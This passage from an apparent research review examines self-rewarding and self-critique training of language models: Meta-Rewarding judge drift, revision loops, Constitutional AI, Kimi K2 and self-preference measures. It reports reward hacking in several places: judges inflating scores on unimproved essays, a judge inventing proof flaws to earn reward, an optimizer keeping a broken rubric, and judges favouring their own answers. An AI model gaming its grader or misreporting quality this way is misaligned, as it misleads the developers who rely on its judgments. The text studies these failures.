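The loop without a meta-judge accounts for about three-quarters of the rise on AlpacaEval. The total rise may be slightly smaller than it looks, because the starting model scored 24.6% when Wu and colleagues ran the test themselves.

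The meta-judge's contribution is harder to isolate. Meta-Rewarding led by only 0.6 points after iteration 3, and most of its final lead of about 4 points appeared in iteration 4, which used no verdict pairs. Judge training could still be responsible, since the trained judge still chose the answer pairs. But the two runs also differed in which checkpoints the experimenters kept and in the length-control parameter $\rho$, which was 0.4 in Meta-Rewarding's last round and 0.1 in the baseline's. With $\rho$ raised to 0.3, the baseline improved only to 35.8%, so length control probably doesn't explain the whole gap. On Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% and the baseline at 27.3%, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly two points either way, so that lead could be due to chance.

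GPT-4 graded every test of the actor, including MT-Bench, and the study used no benchmark with an answer key. The study therefore doesn't show whether Meta-Rewarding lowers scores on such benchmarks, as Yuan and colleagues found the original loop did. Mathematics was among the AlpacaEval categories where the model improved least.

In one comparison, an outside judge produced worse results than the model's own judging. Wu and colleagues used Starling-RM-34B, a separate and much larger reward model, to choose the answer pairs. After one iteration, the length-controlled win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the model judged its own answers. They suspect that Starling favoured long answers.

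### The judge learns to give higher scores

Wu and colleagues also checked which verdicts the meta-judge preferred in the two iterations that used it.

| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring verdict wins | 63.04% | 97.68% |
| First-shown verdict wins, scores equal | 47.79% | 87.75% |
| First-shown verdict wins, scores different | 41.12% | 56.18% |
| First-shown verdict wins, all comparisons | 43.92% | 68.11% |

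After one round of training, the meta-judge almost always chose the verdict with the higher score. When the scores were equal, it chose the verdict that came first 87.75% of the time. Each pair was presented in both orders, so for at least three-quarters of the equal-score pairs, it must have chosen whichever verdict came first in both orders. Little about a verdict other than its score affected the choice.

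Selection can then raise the scores unintentionally. If two verdicts differ by one point and the higher one wins 63% of the time, the winner's score is 0.26 points higher on average. If the higher one wins 97.68% of the time, the average difference is 0.95 points. DPO makes the winning text more likely, and the score is part of that text, so the judge learns to give higher scores. Because the meta-judge has the same weights, a model that has learned to write verdicts of 5 will probably also rate a verdict of 5 as more accurate, which would explain why the preference became so much stronger after a single round.

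Preferring the higher score is sometimes correct, but for a 97.68% preference to be justified, the lower score would have to be wrong in nearly every disagreement. That is hard to believe when the answers were selected because the judge was unsure about them, although only verdicts with trustworthy labels could settle the question.

Wu and colleagues had the starting model answer a set of validation prompts, seven times each, and had successive judges write eleven verdicts on every answer. The mean score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two iterations. Since the model writing the answers had not changed, the increase came from the judge. It closed about two-thirds of the gap between the initial mean and the maximum score of 5. Meanwhile, the later actors were learning to write answers that this judge scored even higher.

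### Whether the standard became looser

The judge clearly became more lenient. It is less clear whether it got worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

Wu and colleagues tested this in three ways. First, they had GPT-4 compare pairs of the starting model's answers in both orders. They kept the roughly 170 pairs on which it chose the same answer both times and had each judge score them. Second, they had each judge pick its own best and worst answers out of seven and checked whether GPT-4 agreed. Third, they compared the judges' scores with human rankings of answers to 190 Open Assistant prompts.

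In the table below, a tie counts as half an agreement. The tie rates aren't in the study but follow from its agreement figures with and without ties.

| Judge | Agreement on GPT-4's pairs | Same, ties removed | Judge's tie rate on GPT-4's pairs | Agreement on the judge's own pairs | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.95% | 56.49% | 8% | 55.80% | 62.81% |
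| After judging examples | 51.48% | 51.79% | 17% | 61.66% | 63.20% |
| Self-rewarding 1 | 56.54% | 57.97% | 18% | 55.17% | 63.04% |
| Self-rewarding 2 | 52.67% | 53.43% | 22% | 54.89% | 64.14% |
| Self-rewarding 3 | 55.65% | 55.90% | 4% | 61.13% | 60.23% |
| Self-rewarding 4 | 52.97% | 53.12% | 5% | 64.44% | 61.48% |
| Meta-Rewarding 1 | 56.54% | 57.23% | 10% | 60.06% | 57.73% |
| Meta-Rewarding 2 | 55.05% | 56.58% | 23% | 61.57% | 66.64% |
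| Meta-Rewarding 3 | 58.63% | 61.24% | 23% | 63.43% | 63.35% |
| Meta-Rewarding 4 | 57.44% | 59.54% | 22% | 64.50% | 62.96% |

On the pairs that GPT-4 chose, every judge scored between 51% and 59%, while a coin toss would score 50%. With about 170 pairs, the standard error is nearly 4 points, so the rise from 55.95% for the starting model to 57.44% for the final judge could easily be due to chance. The final judge also scored less than two standard errors above a coin toss.

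The judges did better on pairs they had chosen themselves. Wu and colleagues emphasize iteration 2, where Meta-Rewarding's agreement with GPT-4, excluding ties, was 12.34 points higher than the baseline's. By iteration 4 that lead had fallen to 0.91 points, and with ties included the two judges were level. Agreement on self-chosen pairs matters because the training loop learns from pairs like these. But each judge chooses different pairs, so a judge's agreement can also rise because its pairs are easier.

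Agreement with people rose to 66.64% in iteration 2, then fell to 62.96%, about the same as the starting model's. Wu and colleagues suggest the decline came because the model's own answers had become too unlike the human-written ones in the test. Agreement peaked after the second round of judge training, when the mean score had already passed 4.7, so at least in this case, ranking improved as the judge became more lenient.

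After training, the judge often gave scores of 4.5, 4.75 or 4.9, although the instructions ask for whole points. The claim that its scoring became finer is based on these fractional scores. In the 2024 version of the paper, Wu and colleagues write that such scores help to separate answers of different quality. They may be right, because DPO needs only the order of the scores, and a judge that uses 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9 consistently can rank answers as well as one that uses 2, 3 and 4.

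The tie rates suggest otherwise. On GPT-4's pairs, the Meta-Rewarding judge tied 10% of the time after iteration 1 and 22–23% from iteration 2 onwards, even though each score was an average of eleven verdicts. The self-rewarding judge also tied often at first, but only 4–5% of the time by iterations 3 and 4. Wu and colleagues no longer make the claim about fractional scores in the 2025 conference version, and in both versions they acknowledge that the drift towards high scores "reduced its ability to discriminate between responses". On the pairs it didn't tie, though, the Meta-Rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 somewhat more often than the baseline did in the last three iterations, so its ability to rank responses had not collapsed.

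*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a case in which the scores cluster much more tightly. During GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not been trained as a judge, graded plans for solving problems. It gave the top mark to 573 of 600 logged samples, or 95.5%. At that rate, if the marks were independent, all eight answers in a group would receive the top mark about 69% of the time, and the judge's scores could not be used to choose between them.

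*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* measures how far the winning and losing answers converge. In a plain self-rewarding run with Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between their scores, assigned by an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold. The paper's remedy takes losing answers from the initial model when they score lower than the current model's worst, and it doesn't change the judge. This keeps the pairs further apart, but a judge that has come to prefer the wrong answers would still choose the wrong winners.

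### Testing the meta-judge against known answers

Wu and colleagues measured the meta-judge only through its effect on the judge. Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, tested meta-judging directly on 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each pair had one objectively correct answer, so every verdict could be marked right or wrong. A meta-judge reviewed the verdicts and kept those it judged reliable, and the researchers counted how many of these were right.

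Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a slightly newer version of the model in the Meta-Rewarding experiment, got 50.29% of its original verdicts right, which is no better than guessing. When it reviewed those verdicts itself, using a short prompt modelled on Meta-Rewarding's, the figure rose only to 51.76%. With GPT-4o as the meta-judge and more detailed criteria, the figure reached 67.77%. Self-review worked better for GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, raising the share of correct verdicts from 61.71% to 68.89%.

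So an 8-billion-parameter model can be nearly useless at recognizing its own correct verdicts on hard questions. Ordinary chat prompts may be easier. Li and colleagues also didn't train on the selected verdicts or check whether the meta-judge favoured higher scores. The 97.68% figure still comes from one training run with one small model.

### Choosing verdict pairs some other way

The score bias enters when the model chooses the winning verdict, and several later methods make that choice differently. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes a method that samples several verdicts on one answer and can pick the winner by known correctness or by majority vote on the score. A majority vote does not inherently favor high scores, but if most of the verdicts are already too generous, it will reinforce them.

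*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) tried both kinds of filter while training an 11-billion-parameter judge of text and images on synthetic pairs. Over four iterations, the judge's benchmark scores rose by about 10% in the first and 3% in each later one. On some tasks, filtering by majority vote eventually did better than filtering by the correct answer, apparently because it kept more training data.

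In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained both the judge and a meta-judge on human scores. The judge reads a mathematical proof, lists its faults and gives it 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs, and the judge's reward was at first $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is the expert's. But the judge could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The team therefore had experts rate the judge's written analyses as well, trained the meta-judge on those ratings, and multiplied the judge's original reward by the meta-judge's rating.

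Multiplying the score reward by the meta-judge's rating prevents the upward push on scores seen in Meta-Rewarding. If the expert gave a proof 0 and the judge gives it 1, the score reward is zero, so the total reward is zero however highly the meta-judge rates the analysis. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The trained meta-judge produced those quality ratings, so they are not an independent check on it.

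In the last two iterations, Shao and colleagues replaced the human labels with automatic ones, using a rule that leans towards strictness. The judge analyses each proof several times, and the meta-judge checks the faults it reports. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. It gets a 1 only if none of the analyses finds a genuine fault. Unclear cases go to experts or are dropped. In spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment.

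Open-ended tasks, such as writing essays or giving advice, offer no such proofs to check. For these tasks, *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) pairs answers so that the way they were produced indicates which should be better. One model, the Challenger, learns to write hard tasks, and another, the Solver, learns to answer them. The judge learns to prefer the Solver's answer to the Challenger's, and an answer assembled from solved subtasks to one the Solver wrote in a single attempt. The judge's own scores are not used to label these pairs.

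The labels were not always right. When Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers, it preferred the Solver's answers to the Challenger's 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later, as the tasks got harder. It preferred the assembled answers 21.1% of the time in the first iteration, but 70–80% of the time late in training, once the Solver could handle the subtasks.

Even so, the actor improved through all ten iterations. With the judge frozen, the actor improved about as much for three iterations, then levelled off and finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. Training also improved the judge's performance on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models. This judge was a separate reward model already trained on a large set of preference data, so the experiment doesn't show whether such pairs would also stabilize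 a judge that shares the actor's weights.

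## Self-critique and revision loops

A score of 2 out of 5 marks an answer as poor but doesn't show what to fix. In a critique loop, the model also writes down what is wrong with its answer, then revises the answer in response.

Critique loops differ in what they update. At use time, the model revises its answer for several rounds without changing its weights. In Constitutional AI, the developer trains a model on the revised answers. In some production systems, such as Kimi K2, the critic keeps learning while it supplies the rewards.

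When a model revises its answers at use time, its scores can rise even if the answers don't improve. This can't be judge drift, because the model isn't training, but anyone measuring drift has to rule it out first.

### Revising an answer without training

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) traces interest in self-correction to 2023. Later studies found self-correction unreliable for reasoning, but reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 then revived interest in it. *Reward Engine* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents that use tools, notes that prompting a model again can by itself account for gains that researchers had credited to the critique. A fair test therefore needs a control in which the model tries again without a critique.

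Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied whether repeated revision improves an essay or only its score. They used one model as both author and judge to revise 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the judge graded the essay from 1 to 10 on criteria such as style and depth, gave an overall grade and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay.

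The author and judge had separate instructions, but each had either one or three earlier rounds in its context. With 23 essays, the four combinations produced 92 sequences of revisions for each of the two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Three people graded every version on the same criteria. No rater saw two versions from the same sequence, so they couldn't favour a version for being the latest. Pan and colleagues also had an "offline" copy of the judge grade each version without seeing the earlier rounds.

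With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones. It had the same weights and criteria as the judge in the loop, so the difference between the two judges came from the conversation.

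One sequence, in which a student describes learning to lead a choral-speaking team, shows how this can look in practice.

| Judge's score | Original | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Depth | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Details | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Originality | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Conventions | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The first revision is a close paraphrase that adds almost no new detail, yet the score for details rose from 5 to 8. The second changed some wording in the opening and added two sentences of reflection at the end. The third repeated the second unchanged, and the score for details fell from 9 to 7. So the judge scored a light rewrite generously, and its scores were noisy enough to differ by two points on identical text.

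When the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores diverged from human scores, and the gap was larger with three shared rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that shared context leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way.

When the judge saw three rounds and the author saw only one, the judge's scores didn't diverge significantly. This counts against the simpler explanation that the judge expects a revision to be better because it can see its own earlier advice. But with only 23 essays per combination, a smaller gap could have gone undetected.

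GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so, and human ratings of its later essays rose. With GPT-3.5, human raters and the judge agreed on continued improvement only in conventions (grammar and punctuation).

### Self-bias over ten rounds

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured the same kind of inflation on tasks with firmer standards. They define self-bias as the average amount by which a model's score for its own output exceeds the output's true quality:

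$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat{s}_i - q_i\big),$$

where $\hat{s}_i$ is the score the model is expected to give output $i$, and $q_i$ is the true quality on the same scale. A positive value means that the model overrates its own work. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in this average, so Xu and colleagues also report how lopsided the errors are, on a scale from 0 for perfectly symmetric to 1.

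The definition of self-bias doesn't include other models' answers. A judge that overrated all models' answers would also have a high self-bias, so the measure can't establish self-preference by itself.

Xu and colleagues tested six models on three tasks:

- **Translation into English** from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, with 100 sentences per language. A minor error costs 1 point and a major one 5, so scores run from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25.
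- **Writing a text that includes about 30 given concepts.** A program checks whether every concept appears.
- **Mathematics problems** with known answers.

In each round, the model criticized and revised its output, and the loop kept the revision only if the model scored it higher. Self-bias grew over the rounds on all three tasks. For translation, the study mostly estimated true quality with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a human reference. As a check, a graduate student graded 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models before the first revision and after the tenth.

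| Self-bias against human grades | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human grades did not measurably improve for any of the three. GPT-3.5's bias rose least, but it had little room to rise. A model can't score itself above 0, so a bias of 21.9 means the human grader gave its translations an average of −21.9 or lower, close to the bottom of the scale.

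In one example, the correct translation describes four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first attempt describes four rats without diabetes that then develop it. Both GPT-4 and the human grader scored this attempt −11. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "without diabetes" to "non-diabetic" and "added" to "elaborated". It then gave the result a perfect 0, while the human grader still gave it −11.

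Revision raised an automatic measure of fluency and understandability for all three models but left the meaning wrong. On the concept task, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 included more of the required concepts at first, but stopped improving after about the fifth round and continued to overestimate their progress.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the model's own criticism with feedback from InstructScore, a separate model that compares a translation with the reference. InstructScore gave each error's location, type and severity, but no corrections. With this feedback, translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini improved steadily, and bias was much lower than with self-feedback. In the mouse example, the human grade for GPT-4's translation rose from −11 to −2 and then −1. The models could evidently fix many of their errors once they had accurate feedback. But the experiment shows the value of a critic with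 access to the right answer, and most self-critique loops have no such critic.

Larger models also did better. Self-bias levelled off after the fifth round in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 but kept growing in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions.

### Score inflation with no change in weights

These experiments used models now several generations old, and the larger or stronger model usually inflated its scores less, so current models may do better on the same tests. But *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports related failures in a model family released in 2026, although its loops revised prompts instead of essays or translations.

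In one case, a model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a judge that graded code from 1 to 5, to bring its grades closer to a set of reference grades. One rewrite replaced the whole grading rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing readable grades, so the software recorded a default of 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the reference grades than the original grades were, and the loop kept the broken prompt. The lower error came from a fault in the surrounding software, not leniency in the judge.

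Wahi also warns that an optimizer that keeps its conversation history during retries can adapt to the grader's objections instead of the task. This resembles the shared-context effect in the essay experiment. However, Wahi's field report is based on single runs, and people supplied the reference grades for only 15 of the 54 code directories, while a calibrated model supplied the rest.

Scores can also rise by chance alone. Suppose a judge's scores for the same answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a five-point scale, and an answer and its ten revisions all deserve exactly 3.6. A loop that scores each version once and keeps the highest will report about 4.4 on average, because it selects the version whose score was most inflated by chance. The judge hasn't changed and the answers are no better. If the same judge scores the chosen answer again, the new score will average 3.6.

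This probably explains part of the growth that Xu and colleagues measured, since their loop accepted a revision only if its score went up. They also tested selection directly, without any training, by having models generate several translations and pick the one they scored highest, as in a self-rewarding loop. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32, self-bias rose from 8.75 to 20.9 for LLaMA2-7B, from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral and from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeekMoE. Rescoring would remove the part due to luck, but not the part due to models consistently favoring certain mistakes.

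When a developer compares an old judge with a new one, both need the same instructions and conversations that contain no earlier rounds. Scores logged during the loop are unsuitable for this comparison, especially the scores of winning answers. A useful control is to run the same number of rounds with training switched off. Any rise in scores during that run must come from something other than changed weights.

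### Training on the revised answers

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used critique and revision to generate training data. They wanted an assistant that refused harmful requests without being evasive, and they wanted to train it without human labels of harmfulness. Instead, people wrote 16 principles, called the "constitution", and some worked examples.

The first stage starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful. If a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it might recommend an app. The developer then asks the assistant how its reply is harmful, and it answers that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The developer next asks for a rewrite, and the new reply advises against the hack and explains why. The developer repeats the critique and rewrite four times, choosing a principle at random each time.

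Bai and colleagues applied this method to 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then fine-tuned a raw language model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. This stage trained a separate model, so the critic's weights didn't change.

Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with a preference model (called a reward model above) trained only on human comparisons. Each successive revision scored higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness, though they caution that such scores become less reliable at high values. When they read the revisions themselves, they found that the first removed most of the harm and that the benefit of later ones was less obvious.

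The critiques may have mattered little for large models. When Bai and colleagues skipped them and asked directly for a revision, large models did about as well, but small ones did worse. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. This fits the point in *Reward Engine* that a second attempt can itself improve a reply. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

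The second stage used AI preferences. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model, typically a pretrained language model, chose the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. The feedback model's probabilities for the two replies became the training labels, so the labels reflected how strongly it favored one over the other. A new preference model learned from these labels and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and then supplied the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning.

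Although an AI wrote the harmlessness labels, this is not strictly a self-rewarding loop, because the labelling was complete before reinforcement learning began and updating the actor couldn't change the preference model. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models more harmless than those trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer non-evasive replies, while the older human labels had often rewarded evasion.

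Even with a fixed judge, too much training made the actor overly harsh or led it to add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to harmful prompts. When the feedback model reasoned step by step, it assigned nearly all the probability to one choice, and the actor trained on those labels gave more extreme replies. Limiting the label probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped.

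*Critique-GRPO* (2025) adds revision to reinforcement learning, so that the model learns from its revised answers as well as its first attempts. With self-critique, the average share of problems solved on the first try was 4.5% higher than with a GRPO baseline. The tests were mathematics and science benchmarks with known answers, so a lenient critic couldn't have inflated this result. With outside critics, the gains were 5.6 to 6.8 points.

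### A critic that keeps learning: Kimi K2

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes self-critique in K2, a large production model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. K2 judges its own answers in creative writing and on open-ended questions, while rewards for mathematics, programming and other tasks with verifiable answers come from answer keys, unit tests and similar checks.

Moonshot first used a mixture of public and in-house preference data to train the model to judge. During reinforcement learning, the actor writes several answers to a prompt, and the critic compares them in pairs against a set of written rubrics. The core rubrics cover clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. Two more rules, meant to stop reward hacking, forbid answers that open by praising the user or the question and answers that explain why they are good. Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for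 particular kinds of instruction. The critic can weigh most of the rubrics against its own prior preferences, so they don't fully determine how it judges.

The critic continues to learn from the checkable tasks. The report gives no training formula, but a natural reading is that if the actor answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets three right, the critic learns to prefer those three. Moonshot's theory is that better judgment on such tasks carries over to essays and advice, and that the critic's standard rises as the actor improves.

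Comparing answers in pairs prevents one form of leniency, in which the critic raises every answer's score. Four answers make six comparisons, so if each comparison has a winner, the answers always average 1.5 wins. K2's training algorithm also subtracts the average reward for each prompt, as GRPO does. But the critic can still change which answers win, and counting wins would not reveal the change.

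The report acknowledges one bias. The rules discourage disclaimers and hedging and reward direct, decisive answers, so the model "may occasionally overstate certainty". Because this bias comes from the written rules themselves, it can do damage even without drift. Training on checkable tasks is unlikely to correct it, because an answer key shows whether an answer is right, but not how much doubt a piece of advice should express.

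The account of K2's self-critique reward doesn't report the critic's accuracy at any point in training or its scores on a fixed test. It also doesn't compare the updated critic with a frozen one or make clear whether the actor and critic still share one set of weights once reinforcement learning begins. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, where people vote between anonymous models' answers. The ranking is good evidence that people liked the finished model, but it doesn't show how much the self-critique contributed or whether the critic got better at judging essays.

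In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot extends the approach to coding, search and other agents. Language-model judges add finer distinctions to verified rewards, using several alternative rubrics so that the actor can't overfit to a single one. In describing these judges, Moonshot doesn't state whether they share the actor's weights or change during training.

Other recent systems make different choices about which models change during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains the judge before the actor, using the median of several stronger models' grades as the target. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains the critic alongside the actor. The critic receives the official task score and explains it instead of choosing its own, with instructions to identify faults and offer no praise.

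*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead lets the actor write the rubrics for its own next update. It argues that a better model will write better rubrics. But this gives the standard another way to change, since even an unchanged judge will score the same answer differently under a different rubric. To measure drift in such a loop, a developer would have to save the old rubrics along with the old weights.

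### DeepSeek's votes

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, used a simpler form of self-judging in the model it released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), when answers were hard to check by program, DeepSeek-V3 voted on them itself, guided by written principles in the manner of Constitutional AI, and the votes served as feedback. The report credits this method with notable gains in subjective evaluations. Its short section on self-rewarding doesn't give the size of those gains, the number of votes or any measurement of the judge over time, and it doesn't say whether the voting model was a fixed version or the one being trained.

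Voting reduces the noise in a judge's verdicts, which would have helped with the essay judge that judged identical text differently. It can't remove an error that the judge makes every time. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that a separate 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge had an average benchmark score of 69.9 with a single verdict, 70.6 with 8 votes and 71.0 with 32. If a judge were right 70% of the time and its mistakes were independent, a majority of nine votes would be right about 90% of the time. The much smaller gain here suggests that most of the mistakes recur from one vote to the next.

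In DeepSeek-V4, the 2026 successor, the actor is also the reward model, so the judge's weights change by design.

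## Self-preference: how far a judge favours its own answers

A judge shows self-preference when it overrates its own answers, relative to some independent standard of quality, more than it overrates other models' answers. The self-bias measure of Xu and colleagues could not isolate this fault, because a judge that overrates its own answers may also overrate everyone else's. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference by its simplest case, in which a judge scores its own text higher than another's although human annotators consider the two equally good.

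### When a high win rate is deserved

In this example with invented figures, models A and B answer the same prompts, and each then picks the better of the two answers to every prompt.

| | A's answers win | B's answers win |
|---|---|---|
| A judges | 70% | 30% |
| B judges | 60% | 40% |

A judge that often picks its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. Suppose models A and B judge the same pairs of answers, one from each model, and A picks its own 70% of the time while B picks its own 40% of the time. A's answers then win 70% of the time when A judges and 60% when B judges, so each model's answers win 10 points more often when their author is the judge. Human ratings can show which judge is responsible for this gap. If human raters prefer A's answers 70% of the time, A is accurate and B overrates itself by 10 points. If they prefer A's answers 60% of the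 time, B is accurate and A overrates itself by 10 points.

This confusion can distort real results badly. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge one another's answers. No judge saw its own text, so they measured favouritism towards a model family, a close relative of self-preference. They write the share of wins that judge $j$ gives to candidate $c$ as

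$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc},$$

where $b_c$ is the candidate's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ is any special treatment by that judge. With four families, the gap between a judge's support for its own family $f$ and its average support for the others is $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, which mixes strength with favouritism. The gap between that judge's support for $f$ and the other judges' average support for $f$ is $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, with the strength gone.

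On the first measure, Qwen looked heavily biased (16 points) and Yi not at all (−0.4 points), and the scores had a 0.95 correlation with the families' ability. On the second, Qwen and Yi had the same bias of 7.6 points. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. All four families' judges favoured their own family's answers on this measure, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

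### Three ways to allow for quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, correct for quality with "gold judgments" from outside models. Let $\delta$ be the true quality gap between the judge's answer and its rival's, and let $b$ be a bonus that the judge gives only to its own answers. The judge then picks its own answer with probability $\sigma(\delta+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the DPO loss, while an unbiased judge would pick it with probability $\sigma(\delta)$. Their DBG score is the average difference over prompts:

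$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta+b) - \sigma(\delta)\big].$$

A majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 stands in for the unbiased judge. On 100 test prompts, the vote agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

After the correction, some judges show no bias towards their own answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, slightly less than the 54.5% in the gold judgments. Comparing it only with Llama, which preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, would have suggested mild favouritism. Small models had much larger DBG scores. With the same Llama model as the rival, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version.

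These scores are hard to compare across pairs of models. A bonus of 0.5 adds 8.7 points to the judge's win rate when $\delta$ is 1 but only 1.8 points when $\delta$ is 3. A judge that guesses also gets a high score if its own answers are poor. If those answers should win 8% of the time and the judge picks winners at random, its DBG score is 42 points without any favouritism, which is close to the result for the smallest Qwen model.

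Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead look only at answers of about equal quality. Two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every answer out of 10, and two answers count as equal if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25. The bias of model $i$ is

$$\beta_i = \rho_i - \rho_i^{\text{null}}.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the share of equal pairs in which the model picks its own answer in both presentation orders. The baseline $\rho_i^{\text{null}}$ is the share of equal pairs written by two other models in which the judge picks the answer designated as the target in both orders.

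In a test of 20 models on 100 prompts, eight clearly favoured their own answers, nine clearly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

The subtraction probably does not remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, though Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Their baseline counts each outside pair twice, with each answer as the target once, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge keeps its choice when the order changes, whatever style the judge likes. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would therefore still get a positive score. The baseline does reveal judges that choose by position alone. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct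 has a bias of almost exactly zero, but only because it hardly ever picked the same answer in both orders.

The most recent of these measurements keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. For an answer by model $j$ to question $q$, with $r_{kqj}$ the rank from judge $k$,

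$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k\neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}.$$

$D$ is 1 if the model that wrote an answer ranks it third and the seven other judges rank it fourth on average. $D$ averaged 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. In simulated consultations with patients, the average was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62.

### How much of it is plain error

Answer keys make it possible to separate deserved preference from the harmful kind. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. They define harmful self-preference as

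$$\text{HSPP} = \frac{\text{pairs where the judge prefers its own wrong answer}}{\text{pairs where its own answer is wrong and the other is right}},$$

averaged over the seven rivals. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer 86% of the time. Yet when it preferred its own answer in a pair with exactly one correct answer, it was right 96.6% of the time. Both can be true because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. If it is right in 95 pairs out of 100, and picks its own answer in all of those and in four of the other five, then 96% of its self-preferring verdicts are correct and its harmful self-preference is still 80%.

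The sceptical case starts from those few wrong answers. A model that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognize the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. For each prompt where the judge's answer lost to a reference answer, they found another model's answer that had also lost to it, and asked the judge to compare that one with the reference. The measure of self-preference is the average difference

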